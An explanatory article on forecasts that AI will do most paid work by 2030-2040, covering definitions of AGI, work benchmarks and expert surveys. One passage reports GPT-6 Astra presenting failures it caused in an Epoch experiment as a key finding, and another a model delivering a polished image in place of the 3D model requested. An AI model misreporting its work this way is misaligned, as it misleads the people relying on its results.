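# When AI might do most economically valuable work, and whether it could run companies

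## The claim and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs tasks that otherwise require human thought, such as drafting a contract, finding a fault in a program or planning a delivery route. Some forecasters expect AI systems to become able to do most paid work between 2030 and 2040. Some also expect AI to make the major decisions of many companies, while humans remain the legal owners and directors. The forecast draws on computer science, economics and company law, and combines several claims, any of which could be wrong even if others are right.

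### Five premises

In plain words, the claim is that machines will soon be able to do most of what people earn money for, that firms will have them do it, and that people will go on owning companies which they no longer really run. It rests on five premises:

1. AI becomes able to do most paid work by a given date.
2. It does that work at a cost that competes with human wages.
3. Firms adopt it.
4. The work it takes over includes major corporate decisions, such as whether to buy a rival or close a factory.
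5. Humans keep the legal rights over firms but not necessarily the effective control, meaning the power to determine what a firm in fact does.

Capability means what an AI system can do at a stated quality and cost, whether or not anyone uses it for that. Adoption means use in working firms.

Each premise can be true without the next. For example, an AI system might settle an insurance company's claims as well as its employees do but cost more to run than their wages. Researchers differ on whether that would count as success. The survey definition in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) includes systems that cost up to five times as much as the equivalent human labour. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) counted a capability as achieved only when an AI system matched humans on both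 price and reliability.

Even a cheap system might go unused, for example because a regulator requires a human signature on every refused claim, or because the records are in old databases that the AI cannot reach. Karger and colleagues told their forecasters to consider that regulation, social norms or the difficulty of fitting new systems into old ones could cause such delays.

Even if the insurer automates its claims, its directors might still decide for themselves whether to stop selling flood cover. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* lists "deciding what is worth doing" as a key long-term role for people, though this is as much a hope as a forecast. The directors could also leave the flood decision to an AI and keep effective control, provided that they understood its reasons and could overrule it. The last premise could also fail if legislators granted AI systems legal rights over firms.

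People who seem to disagree about dates are often forecasting different events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted and researchers checked, distinguishes when a capability first exists, when it is deployed, and when it measurably affects society. A computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 could both be right. Similarly, a survey by Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about long-run economic outcomes mainly because they differed on what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they differed on how fast AI would improve.

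The whole claim requires all five premises, so it cannot be more likely than the least likely of them. If someone gives the first premise a probability of 80%, and each later premise 80% given that the earlier ones hold, the whole claim has a probability of 0.8^5, or about 33%. Parts of the claim can still be true if a premise is false. For example, one firm could let an AI choose its acquisitions in an economy where people still did most of the work.

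### The charter definition

The phrase "most economically valuable work" comes from OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, which defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) quoted this definition on 10 April, and it remains on OpenAI's site. The idea is older, and *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) notes close parallels with a 2005 paper by Nilsson.

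Under OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft, Microsoft was to lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived, so for some years money depended on what counted as AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows the companies' attempts to find a test they could apply. According to press reports, a 2023 agreement tied AGI to systems able to generate the full profits owed to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion. A popular subscription service might in principle pass that test while doing only a small part of the economy's work. In October 2025 the companies added an independent expert panel to verify any declaration of AGI. In April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Willison concludes that the AGI clause is dead. A day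 earlier, in *Our principles*, Altman (2026) had kept AGI as the company's mission without defining it.

The wording was hard to apply because it leaves so much undefined. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026), a preprint that grades rival definitions of AGI, finds that the wording sets no clear boundaries for occupations, quality, supervision, cost or time. Sarma and colleagues add that it is unclear which tasks qualify and what "most" means. The answer can change from yes to no depending on how work is measured, whether physical work counts, whether the work is today's or that of some later time, and whether AI must actually be doing the work or only be able to do it.

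Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) take a firm view on the last of these in *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper that proposes graded levels of AGI. They like the charter's focus on what a system achieves rather than how it works internally. But they worry that the wording seems to require deployment, because a system creates economic value only when somebody uses it. Law, ethics or custom might keep a system out of a job it is able to do, so they would count ability alone. That choice suits a question about what machines can do, but it does not address the adoption premise.

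### Counting work

A task is one piece of work within a job, such as reconciling an account. Most jobs include many tasks. A clerk who reconciles accounts also chases late payers, answers colleagues' questions and notices when an invoice looks odd. An AI that takes over the reconciling changes the clerk's job without doing all of it.

A forecaster can measure "most work" by tasks, hours, wages or whole occupations, and the results can differ widely. For example, an economy might have 100 people in three occupations, all working the same hours. Within each occupation, every task takes the same amount of time.

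| Occupation | Workers | Pay each | Tasks in the job | Tasks AI can do | Total wages | Wages for the tasks AI can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 25 | $20,000 | 10 | 9 | $0.50m | $0.45m |
| Electricians | 50 | $50,000 | 5 | 1 | $2.50m | $0.50m |
| Managers | 25 | $80,000 | 5 | 2 | $2.00m | $0.80m |
| All | 100 | | 20 | 12 | $5.00m | $1.75m |

AI can do 12 of the 20 tasks, or 60%. Those tasks fill only 42.5% of working hours, because clerks, whose job AI can almost entirely do, are only a quarter of the workforce. The tasks' share of total wages is lower still, at 35%, because clerks also earn the least. AI cannot do the whole of any occupation, so its share of occupations is zero. A newspaper could truthfully report that AI can do most of the work in this economy or about a third of it, depending on whether it counted tasks or wages.

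The wage-bill share, which is the share of all wages paid for a given set of tasks, comes closest to the words "economically valuable". But dividing a clerk's pay evenly over the week assumes that each hour is worth the same to the employer, when the one task that AI cannot do may be the main reason for employing a clerk. The measure also leaves out unpaid work, such as a parent's care of a child, although it counts a nanny's. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) makes this objection to the charter's definition, arguing that it assumes other types of work are less valuable. Expert surveys mostly avoid the word "most" by setting stricter milestones. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than workers, and full automation of labour (FAOL) requires that people could build machines to do the same for every occupation.

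The figures also depend on whether physical work counts. Excluding the electricians raises AI's share in the invented economy to 73% of tasks, 65% of hours and exactly half of wages, with no improvement in the AI. OpenAI's charter does not specify whether physical work is included. Morris and colleagues suggest that the company did not mean to include robotics, since it closed its robotics research division in 2021, but a decision about research priorities that year is weak evidence of what a sentence written in 2018 meant.

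The choice of measure also matters in real economies. In *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, Dingel and Neiman (2020) estimated that people could do 37% of US jobs entirely from home, and that those jobs accounted for 46% of all wages. The wage share is larger because these jobs tend to pay more. An AI that could do all of them and nothing else would fall short of "most" by either measure. In practice it would also do parts of many other jobs, which might bring its share above half.

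Forecasters can close these gaps by writing longer definitions. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each, at no more than five times the human cost. This definition excludes physical tasks and specifies the quality, breadth and price of the work. But a footnote to the same article describes the milestone differently, as the first year in which a commercial system beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. A system could meet the first definition years before the second.

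### Today's work and the work of the time

The institute's definition also measures AI against human performance in 2025. The history of farming shows why fixing a year matters.

In 1820, 72% of the US workforce was in farming, according to Olmstead's *Agriculture*, a chapter of a statistical history of the United States. An acre of wheat then took fifty to sixty hours of labour with a walking plough, a sickle and a flail. Horse-drawn machinery had cut that to eight to ten hours by 1890, and tractors and combines had cut it to three or four by 1930. Farming's share of the workforce fell to 38% in 1900 and 2.4% in 2000. By 2022, jobs on farms made up 1.2% of US employment, according to Kassel (2023), in *Agriculture and its related industries provide 10.4 percent of U.S. employment*.

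A prediction in 1820 that machines would take over most of the labour of the time would have been broadly right, but people still had paid work because they moved into other occupations. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Proportional employment in occupational categories, 1910 and 2000*, professional and technical workers grow from 4.4% of employment to 23.3%, and clerical workers from 5.2% to 17.4%. *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) estimates that most current employment is in specialties that appeared after 1940, based on successive editions of the index that US census staff use to classify job titles. Fingernail technicians entered the index in 2000 and solar photovoltaic electricians in 2018.

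*AGI Defined*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, jokes that OpenAI's definition, if written in the early 1900s, would have described the internal combustion engine. An engine needs a driver, so it is hardly "highly autonomous", but the definition is still ambiguous about which work counts. "Most work" could mean most of today's work, which is a fixed list that machines can work through, or most of the work people do at any given time, which changes as they shift towards tasks that machines cannot yet do or that customers prefer a person to do. AI could therefore master most of the paid tasks of 2025 by 2035 while the majority of adults still have full-time jobs.

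Whether that happens depends on where new work comes from. Autor and colleagues found that it followed innovations that extended what an occupation could offer, as solar cells did for electricians, but not innovations that only replaced an occupation's labour. A tractor also could not learn the jobs that former farm workers moved into, whereas a sufficiently general AI might learn new tasks about as fast as people invent them. The farming record is therefore good evidence that one reading of the claim can be true while the other is false, but weaker evidence that this will happen again.

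### Agents and companies

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to pursue a goal over many steps, without a person approving each one. A chatbot can answer a question about an overdue invoice, while an agent told to clear the overdue invoices can open the accounting software, match each invoice to an order, write to a supplier about a discrepancy and schedule the payment. A person authorizes the whole job once and may look only at the result. The premise about corporate decisions extends this arrangement to setting the firm's direction.

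A company is a legal person, which means it can own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name. Its shareholders elect the directors. The directors, acting together as the board, have the legal authority to direct the company, and they appoint officers, such as a chief executive and a head of finance, to run it day to day. The officers delegate to managers and other employees. Shareholders seldom decide business questions themselves, though they usually vote on a few very large ones, such as a merger. In a small firm, one person may be the only shareholder, the only director and the chief executive.

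Before a company orders a factory closed, the decision typically passes up this chain. Analysts collect the figures, the head of finance compares the options, the chief executive recommends one and the board approves it. The company could use AI at any of these steps. An AI agent could collect the figures, choose which options to compare and write the recommendation, and the directors could approve it with no way to check the work. The directors would still have legal control, the recognised right to decide, but the agent would have much of the effective control, even though no one had formally given it any authority over the factory.

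In late 2026 the leading AI systems are general-purpose models that work with text, images and code and can operate ordinary software. They run as agents, alone or in teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have improved faster than some forecasters expected. In April and May the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panels to predict the longest software task, in hours of human effort, that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The median answers were between three and four hours, and a model had reached three hours and six minutes before the survey closed.

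## How much paid work AI can already do

Software tasks like these are a small part of paid work. To learn about the rest, researchers have given AI systems work that people do for a living and asked human judges whether the results were good enough. In the newest published results, the best AI succeeds on about two-fifths of the work in one test, about three-quarters in another and none in a third. These figures can all be right because the tests include different work and define success differently.

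### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a commercial transaction. It collects 240 projects that professionals had already completed, mostly freelancers on the marketplace Upwork. Each project has a written brief, the files needed to do it, and the professional's finished work. The projects include animated advertisements, floor plans, 3D models of jewellery, video games and data analysis. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the mean was 28.9 hours and $633.

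An AI agent receives the brief and the files and has to deliver finished work without asking questions. Three people compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. The researchers first tried a checklist for each project, but found that work could satisfy the checklist and still fall short of professional standards. Evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but agreement was easier to reach because nearly everything failed at first, often for obvious reasons. The researchers expect agreement to fall as the AI's work improves.

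In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or about six. These were cheap projects, worth $1,720 of the $143,991 total, or 1.2%. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of all the AI deliverables, missing parts in 36% and corrupted files in about 18%. One typical failure was an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. The few successes were mostly in audio, images, report writing and code for interactive charts.

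The best score has since risen more than sixteenfold. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by mid-2026, according to *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, an update from the Center for AI Safety, one of the two organisations behind the index. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% for the model of that name, or about 99 of the 240 projects. The next best model in Anthropic's table, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 21.3%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8%.

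Part of the rise in scores up to mid-2026 came from giving the agents more time, tools and money. In the original test, an AI deliverable cost $2.34 on average to produce, and sessions in one of the main set-ups ended after an hour by default. The Center for AI Safety later allowed up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications, and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. The scores therefore measure a model together with its tools and budget. This is reasonable, since a firm would also supply both, but $150 is not far below the $200 a person charged for the median project.

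The index leaves out much remote work. Mazeika and colleagues excluded jobs that require contact with the client, such as tutoring; jobs that require a team, such as project management; and work whose quality shows only later, such as improving a website's position in search results. An AI could score 100% and still be worse than people at all of these. But they also dropped content writing because AI could already do many of those projects, which makes the score lower than it would be for a representative sample of the marketplace.

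### Text-based tasks in most occupations

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a study from MIT's FutureTech group, tested AI on a much wider range of work, in much smaller pieces. The researchers started from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of the tasks that make up each occupation. They used GPT-4 to select the tasks on which a language model like it could save at least 10% of a worker's time, which left 11,768 of 18,786. GPT-5 then wrote short examples of each task that included all the necessary information.

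The study's results cover 6,648 of these tasks. Forty-one models, released between June 2023 and August 2025, wrote answers of up to 700 words. People with at least six months' experience in the relevant occupation rated them, without being told that AI had written them, and produced more than 60,000 ratings on a scale from 1 to 9. The scale describes how a manager would see the answer:

- At 1 to 3, someone would have to redo most or all of the work.
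- At 4 to 6, the answer is useful after editing.
- At 7, it is "minimally sufficient": the manager could use it as it stands, but an average worker would have done better.
- At 8, it matches an average worker, and at 9 it is better.

Across all the models, 60% of answers scored at least 7, about 50% scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9. The 50% figure is the relevant one for an employer who wants work as good as the current staff's, and the 27% figure is the relevant one for an employer who hopes for better work.

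The "text-based" category excludes physical work, opening and editing files, navigating a company's software, and any task that takes repeated conversations with other people. It includes a repair technician's written instructions but not the repair itself, which helps explain why installation, maintenance and repair had the highest success rate of any group of occupations, at 69%, while law had the lowest, at just under 50%.

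On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate at the minimally sufficient level rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Mertens and colleagues extend this trend with a logistic model, in which the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) grow by the same factor over equal periods. The odds rose from 60/40, or 1.5, to 70/30, or about 2.3, which is a factor of 1.56 in five quarters. If they kept growing at that rate for four more five-quarter periods, they would reach almost 14 in the third quarter of 2030, which is a success rate of about 93%.

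The study projects that AI's success rate in 2030 will be 88% to 97% at minimally sufficient quality, depending on the length of the task. The range is 85% to 96% at the quality of an average worker and 78% to 91% for better work than that. Mertens and colleagues call these upper bounds because growth in computing power may slow down. There was little sign of a slowdown by late 2026. The newest model in the study dates from August 2025, and almost all of the rise on the Remote Labor Index came after that. A more lasting problem is that the projection covers short, self-contained exercises, and even a 97% success rate on those would not show how often AI succeeds when it has to find the information itself.

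### Work by professionals

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) uses real files and longer tasks than the MIT study. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks based on their own work. The tasks cover 44 mainly digital occupations, including editors, social workers and real estate agents, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year in the United States. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals from the same occupation compared the AI's work with a human expert's, without being told which was which.

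In the first results, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons. In updated results, several models score above 50%, and the best scores about 74%. The judges agreed with each other only 71% of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

A win rate also counts all losses equally, although a firm that can tolerate many dull slides may not be able to tolerate one wrong diagnosis. When Patwardhan and colleagues asked additional experts to review the comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, they most often judged its work acceptable but weaker than the human's. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or worse, and about 3% were "catastrophic", a category that includes errors like a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer.

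The research organisation Epoch AI has judged AI systems by a stricter standard, the one it sets for its own employees. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI systems some of the organisation's regular work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The two best, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, yet Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the output of the models it was studying so tightly that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Hong (2026) repeated the exercise with newer systems in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none of the six met the standard either.

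### Why the tests disagree

| Source of the test | Work | Success means | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | 240 freelance projects, median 11.5 hours | A reasonable client would accept it, and it is as good as the professional's | 41.3% |
| Mertens and colleagues | 12,078 written exercises, median 2.75 hours | A manager could use it without edits | Just over 70% on 1.5-hour tasks, with models up to August 2025 |
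| Patwardhan and colleagues | 220 professional tasks, median 5 hours | An expert rates it at least as good as a professional's | About 74% |
| Hong and colleagues | Regular work at one research organisation | The employer would accept it without revision | None |

The length of the work explains less of the difference in success than one might expect. In the MIT data, a tenfold increase in the time a person needs lowers the success rate by only about 6.6 percentage points. On the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that success did not fall with length. In mid-2026, models still could not transcribe music, which is quick for a skilled person, but they finished in minutes some coding that would take a person hours. Success does decline steadily with length on GDPval, and on the software tasks that the evaluation group METR uses to estimate its time horizon, a measure of how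 long a task AI can complete. The MIT data may also understate the decline, because few jobs that take a person several days end in a 700-word document.

How much context the AI is given matters more. Patwardhan and colleagues cut their GDPval tasks to less than half their length, leaving out details such as where to find a figure in the files or how to approach the problem. GPT-5 then did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out what was missing. The MIT exercises and the standard GDPval tasks supply all the context. AI does worst on Epoch's tasks, which require it to gather context for itself, as an employee would.

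The tests also tolerate different amounts of error. In the MIT study, an answer can pass even if an average worker would have done better. Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index were told to fail a project as soon as they found a flaw that made it unusable. In Epoch's results, the same work scores 65% if each requirement counts separately and zero if all of them have to be met.

Finally, the researchers chose their tasks in ways that push the scores in opposite directions. Mertens and colleagues kept only tasks that a language model was likely to help with, which raises their success rate. Mazeika and colleagues removed a type of work that AI already did well. Hong and colleagues likewise dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If researchers keep removing tasks that AI does well,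 scores can stay low even as AI becomes able to do more work.

### Errors over many steps

Small error rates on individual steps can add up to a large error rate for a whole job. Suppose that an AI agent prepares a company's monthly accounts in 20 steps and gets each step right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent and any one of them spoils the accounts, the chance of a correct result is 0.95^20, or about 36%. To get the whole job right 95% of the time, the agent would need to get each step right about 99.7% of the time.

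Checking greatly reduces these errors. Suppose a checker looks at every step, catches 80% of the errors, and has the agent redo each faulty step once. The checker misses an error in 1% of steps (0.05 × 0.2), and the agent gets the step wrong again in another 0.2% (0.05 × 0.8 × 0.05). The error rate per step therefore falls from 5% to 1.2%, and the chance of correct accounts rises to 79%.

| Arrangement | Each step right | Whole job right |
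|---|---|---|
| No checking | 95% | 36% |
| Checker catches 80% of errors, and half of the second attempts fail | 97% | 54% |
| Checker catches 80% of errors, and 5% of the second attempts fail | 98.8% | 79% |
| Checker catches every error, and 5% of the second attempts fail | 99.75% | 95% |

The second row describes an agent that has misunderstood something, such as which costs belong to which month, and so tends to repeat its mistake. The timing of the checks also matters. With a perfect checker at every step, the agent repeats one step per job on average. If the same checker looks only at the finished accounts and allows up to three attempts, the agent has a 74% chance of success and does the whole job about twice on average.

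Developers already use this kind of checking. The Center for AI Safety had a second AI agent review each freelance project as a demanding client would and send it back for revision, which improved the results. In the GDPval experiments, GPT-5's win rate rose by about five percentage points when the model was told to inspect its finished files and fix any faults, and was also given some better tools.

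AI cannot yet reliably check such work, however. The Center for AI Safety also built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it to match human verdicts on older models. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators had passed 6.25%, so people would have rejected at least 65% of the work it accepted. A judge can make this mistake by relying on pictures of the work. For one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom that came from an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and misshapen, which a judge would have noticed only by opening the 3D file.

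The simple calculation underestimates how often AI can complete long jobs. If each step had a 5% chance of ruining the job, a 200-step job would succeed less than once in 10,000 attempts, but the MIT data show only a small drop in success for tasks ten times as long. Mertens and colleagues suggest that the number of steps that all have to go right may grow slowly as tasks get longer. Agents can also recover from many mistakes. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, found that GPT-6 Astra took 24 turns per GDPval task and Claude Fable 5.1 took 60. If each turn had a 95% chance of success and the models could not recover from mistakes, they would finish 29% and 5% of the tasks, respectively, well below the win rates that earlier models reached.

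Human review takes up much of the time that AI saves. A GDPval task takes an expert 404 minutes on average, and reviewing the AI's version takes 109. GPT-5 produced its version in roughly four and a half minutes, but only 39% of its work was good enough. If the expert reviews everything and redoes the failures from scratch, the average time per task is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, a saving of 11%. With the older GPT-4o, which succeeded 12.5% of the time, the expert would have been faster without AI. If the success rate were 74% and the other figures stayed the same, the saving would be 46%. Even a perfect model would save only 72% if an expert still reviewed all its work.

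### From test scores to a share of work

The tests behind these scores cover only part of the economy, so the scores don't measure the share of paid work that AI can do. *A benchmark map of the US economy*, by Mercor, a company that has its own benchmark, matches the tasks in O\*NET to 29 public tests that AI has not yet mastered. The tests cover 924 of 18,797 tasks. Only 208 of 923 occupations, including 12 of the 89 in the main health care group, have at least one task with five or more test questions. The tests include almost no physical work and almost no jobs that consist of looking after something for months, such as running a business.

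According to the MIT figures, language models could help with about 63% of all O\*NET tasks, and the best models of 2025 gave usable answers to a little over 70% of the exercises based on such tasks. Multiplying the two gives a rough estimate of 44% of tasks. The same calculation with the projection for 2030 gives 55% to 61%, which would just count as "most" of today's tasks. This method overestimates what AI can do by treating partly written tasks as if they were all writing, but it may also miss some tasks because the exercises did not test the newest agents' ability to operate software.

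The share of a job's tasks that AI can help with can differ from the share of working time those tasks take up. Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks*, estimated how long US workers spend on each O\*NET task, using government data on how often they do it and a language model's judgements of which tasks take longer. Language models could help with 44% of a massage therapist's tasks, such as keeping records and writing treatment plans, but these take up only 16% of the therapist's time. In most occupations, AI's share is likewise lower when measured by time than by tasks. In the occupations most open to AI, it is higher by time, because analysis, research and writing take up much of the working day. AI's share of the wage bill could be higher than its share of hours, since analysts tend to earn more than massage therapists.

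## What surveys of experts say about dates

Tests can only measure existing AI systems, so researchers have asked experts when AI might do the work it can't do yet. The median answers range from 2030 to 2116. Much of this range comes from differences in who answered and how the question was worded.

### One survey with two dates

The largest of these surveys is the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* by AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI may develop. It questioned 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047, provided that science continued without serious disruption. For full automation of labor (FAOL), the forecast did not reach 50% until 2116.

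The forecast puts FAOL 69 years after HLMI, even though the two milestones are close in meaning. HLMI concerns every task, and FAOL concerns every occupation. If an occupation is made up of tasks, machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, so FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI.

AI Impacts asked some participants about HLMI and others about FAOL, so no researcher had to hold both views. But both groups came from the same pool of researchers, so the difference between their answers is more likely due to the wording of the questions than to who was asked.

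One possible reason is that "full automation of labour" sounds like a change in the economy. The definition requires only that people could build the machines, but Sarma and colleagues' review of AGI forecasts describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well. If specialists can read it that way, some survey respondents probably did too. They would then have been forecasting adoption, which regulators and old databases can slow, while the HLMI group forecast capability.

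Another possible reason is that respondents associate "task" with something like an exam question, and "occupation" with someone like a surgeon, who also calms a frightened patient and takes the blame if the operation goes wrong. Calming patients and taking blame are tasks too, but a respondent thinking about tasks in general could easily forget them. If this explanation is right, the HLMI dates are too early.

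AI Impacts also asked each question in two ways. Half of the participants estimated the probability that the milestone would arrive within a given number of years, and the other half estimated the number of years until the milestone would reach a given probability. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis of the 2023 data, reports the raw medians.

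| Question | Median answer for HLMI | Median answer for FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | not asked | 10% |
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |

People asked when HLMI would have a 50% chance of arriving typically said in 20 years (2043). Those asked how likely HLMI was within a given number of years typically reached 50% only at 40 years (2063). The form of the question changed the typical answer by two decades, separately from any difference between asking about tasks and asking about occupations.

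The same effect appears in questions about single occupations. About 85% of the researchers who named a date for a 50% chance of automating retail sales chose 2043 or earlier. Among those who instead estimated the probability of automation by 2043, the median was only 50%. One explanation is that asking for a date implies that the event will happen eventually, while a sceptic asked for a probability can answer zero.

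For a claim about 2030 to 2040, the 20-year row matters most. The typical researcher gave a 30% chance of HLMI and a 2% chance of FAOL by 2043. Someone could quote the first figure to show that experts take the claim seriously, or the second to show that they dismiss it.

### Combining the answers

Each participant gave three answers, each linking a year to a probability. AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve to each participant's answers, then averaged the probabilities on those curves for each year. The median date, such as 2047, is the year in which that average reaches 50%.

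Averaging the years people gave would not work, because a few answers were enormous. The mean time until a 50% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70. Averaging probabilities avoids this problem, since no answer can exceed 100%, but it gives a lot of weight to a confident minority. The mean probability of FAOL within 20 years was 12.3%, about six times the median of 2%.

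Adamczewski made two changes to the earlier analyses that shift the dates substantially, pooling the HLMI and FAOL answers into one forecast for the automation of "all tasks or occupations" and using the median probability for each year instead of the mean. The other two changes were to show the range of opinion among the researchers and to fit curves that pass exactly through each person's three points. Fitting the curves this way barely changes the combined result.

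| Forecast | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both pooled, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(Adamczewski's table has 2110 for the FAOL median, slightly earlier than the published 2116.)

One argument for pooling the HLMI and FAOL answers into a single date is fairness, because writers then can't report one answer and leave out the other. Adamczewski found that writers had reported the HLMI date far more widely, so most readers had seen only the earlier of two answers to nearly the same question.

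Whether 2073 is a better forecast than 2047 depends on why the HLMI and FAOL answers differ. If the FAOL group was thinking about adoption, pooling mixes adoption with capability, and the HLMI date is the better guide to capability. If the HLMI group overlooked the harder parts of jobs, the FAOL answers are a useful correction. The survey data are not enough to determine which explanation is right. Adamczewski reports only moderate confidence that pooling improves the forecast, and very low confidence that the median is better than the mean.

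The change greatly affects the forecasts for the 2030s. The original method gives HLMI a 20% chance by 2031. The pooled forecast doesn't give automation a 20% chance until 2048, partly because a median gives less weight to the minority who expect it soon.

The researchers also disagreed more than any single curve can show. A quarter of them put the chance of automation by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%. For FAOL by 2080 or 2100, one large group gave probabilities near zero and another gave probabilities near 100%, so hardly anyone held the average view.

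These answers are also old, since the researchers gave them in October 2023 and AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, fourteen months apart, the median date for HLMI had already moved 13 years closer, from 2060 to 2047, and the date for FAOL had moved 48 years closer, from 2164 to 2116. Part of the shift may reflect a change in who took part, since AI Impacts had expanded the survey from about 700 researchers at two venues to 2,778 at six. Even so, a forecast that can move by more than a decade in little over a year is weak evidence about which decade to expect.

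### A panel that predicts its own verdict

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is more recent. It regularly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and economists, as well as members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with an excellent record of predicting world events). Its eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

The survey wave used the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI, which requires a system to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree AGI existed. If that happened, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave similar forecasts, with the same 80% chance and a median date of 2047.

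The date of 2050 is easy to misread, because it applies only if AGI arrives this century. To get the overall chance by a given year, one has to multiply by 80%:

- by 2039, 0.8 × 25% = 20%
- by 2050, 0.8 × 50% = 40%
- by 2065, 0.8 × 75% = 60%

The overall chance therefore reaches 50% only in the late 2050s, and the chance before 2040 is about one in five. Both figures are approximate, because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other.

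The experts were also predicting opinion, since they gave the probability that more than half of LEAP's panellists would agree that AGI existed. A vote of informed people gives the institute a practical way to settle the question, because nobody is likely to test an AI in every office occupation. But a majority might not agree until years after such a system exists if panellists argue about whether it outperforms the best tax lawyers. They could also agree too early if they are impressed by a system before anyone has checked its performance.

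For an earlier LEAP question, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the rapid one, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. The institute asked experts what share of the panel would say that the world most closely matched each scenario. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance that the scenario would happen, although it had asked experts to predict the panel's views.

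The share of the panel expected to choose the rapid scenario can differ from the probability of that scenario. A forecaster who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of the panel to mistake it for rapid progress, should answer 23%. Another forecaster might give rapid progress a 23% chance and expect the whole panel to judge correctly whether or not it happens. That forecaster should also answer 23%, which is the average over the two outcomes.

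Critics, including a blogger who writes as titotal, pointed this out in November 2025, and the institute corrected its report. The discussion of *Introducing LEAP* records the new wording, under which the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. The original version had already spread, and in December Wladawsky-Berger (2025) wrote on a technology blog that experts saw "only a 23% chance" of rapid progress.

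The AGI question in Wave 8 is about the probability of a definite event, a majority vote, so it does not have this fault. Readers can still mistake the answers for a forecast of the technology alone.

Wave 8 also included a question about AI's impact by 2040, rather than its capabilities. The question used the Technological Richter Scale, on which the writer Nate Silver ranks technologies by their effect on society. Electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, experts gave AI a 24% chance of level 9 and an 11% chance of level 10 by 2040.

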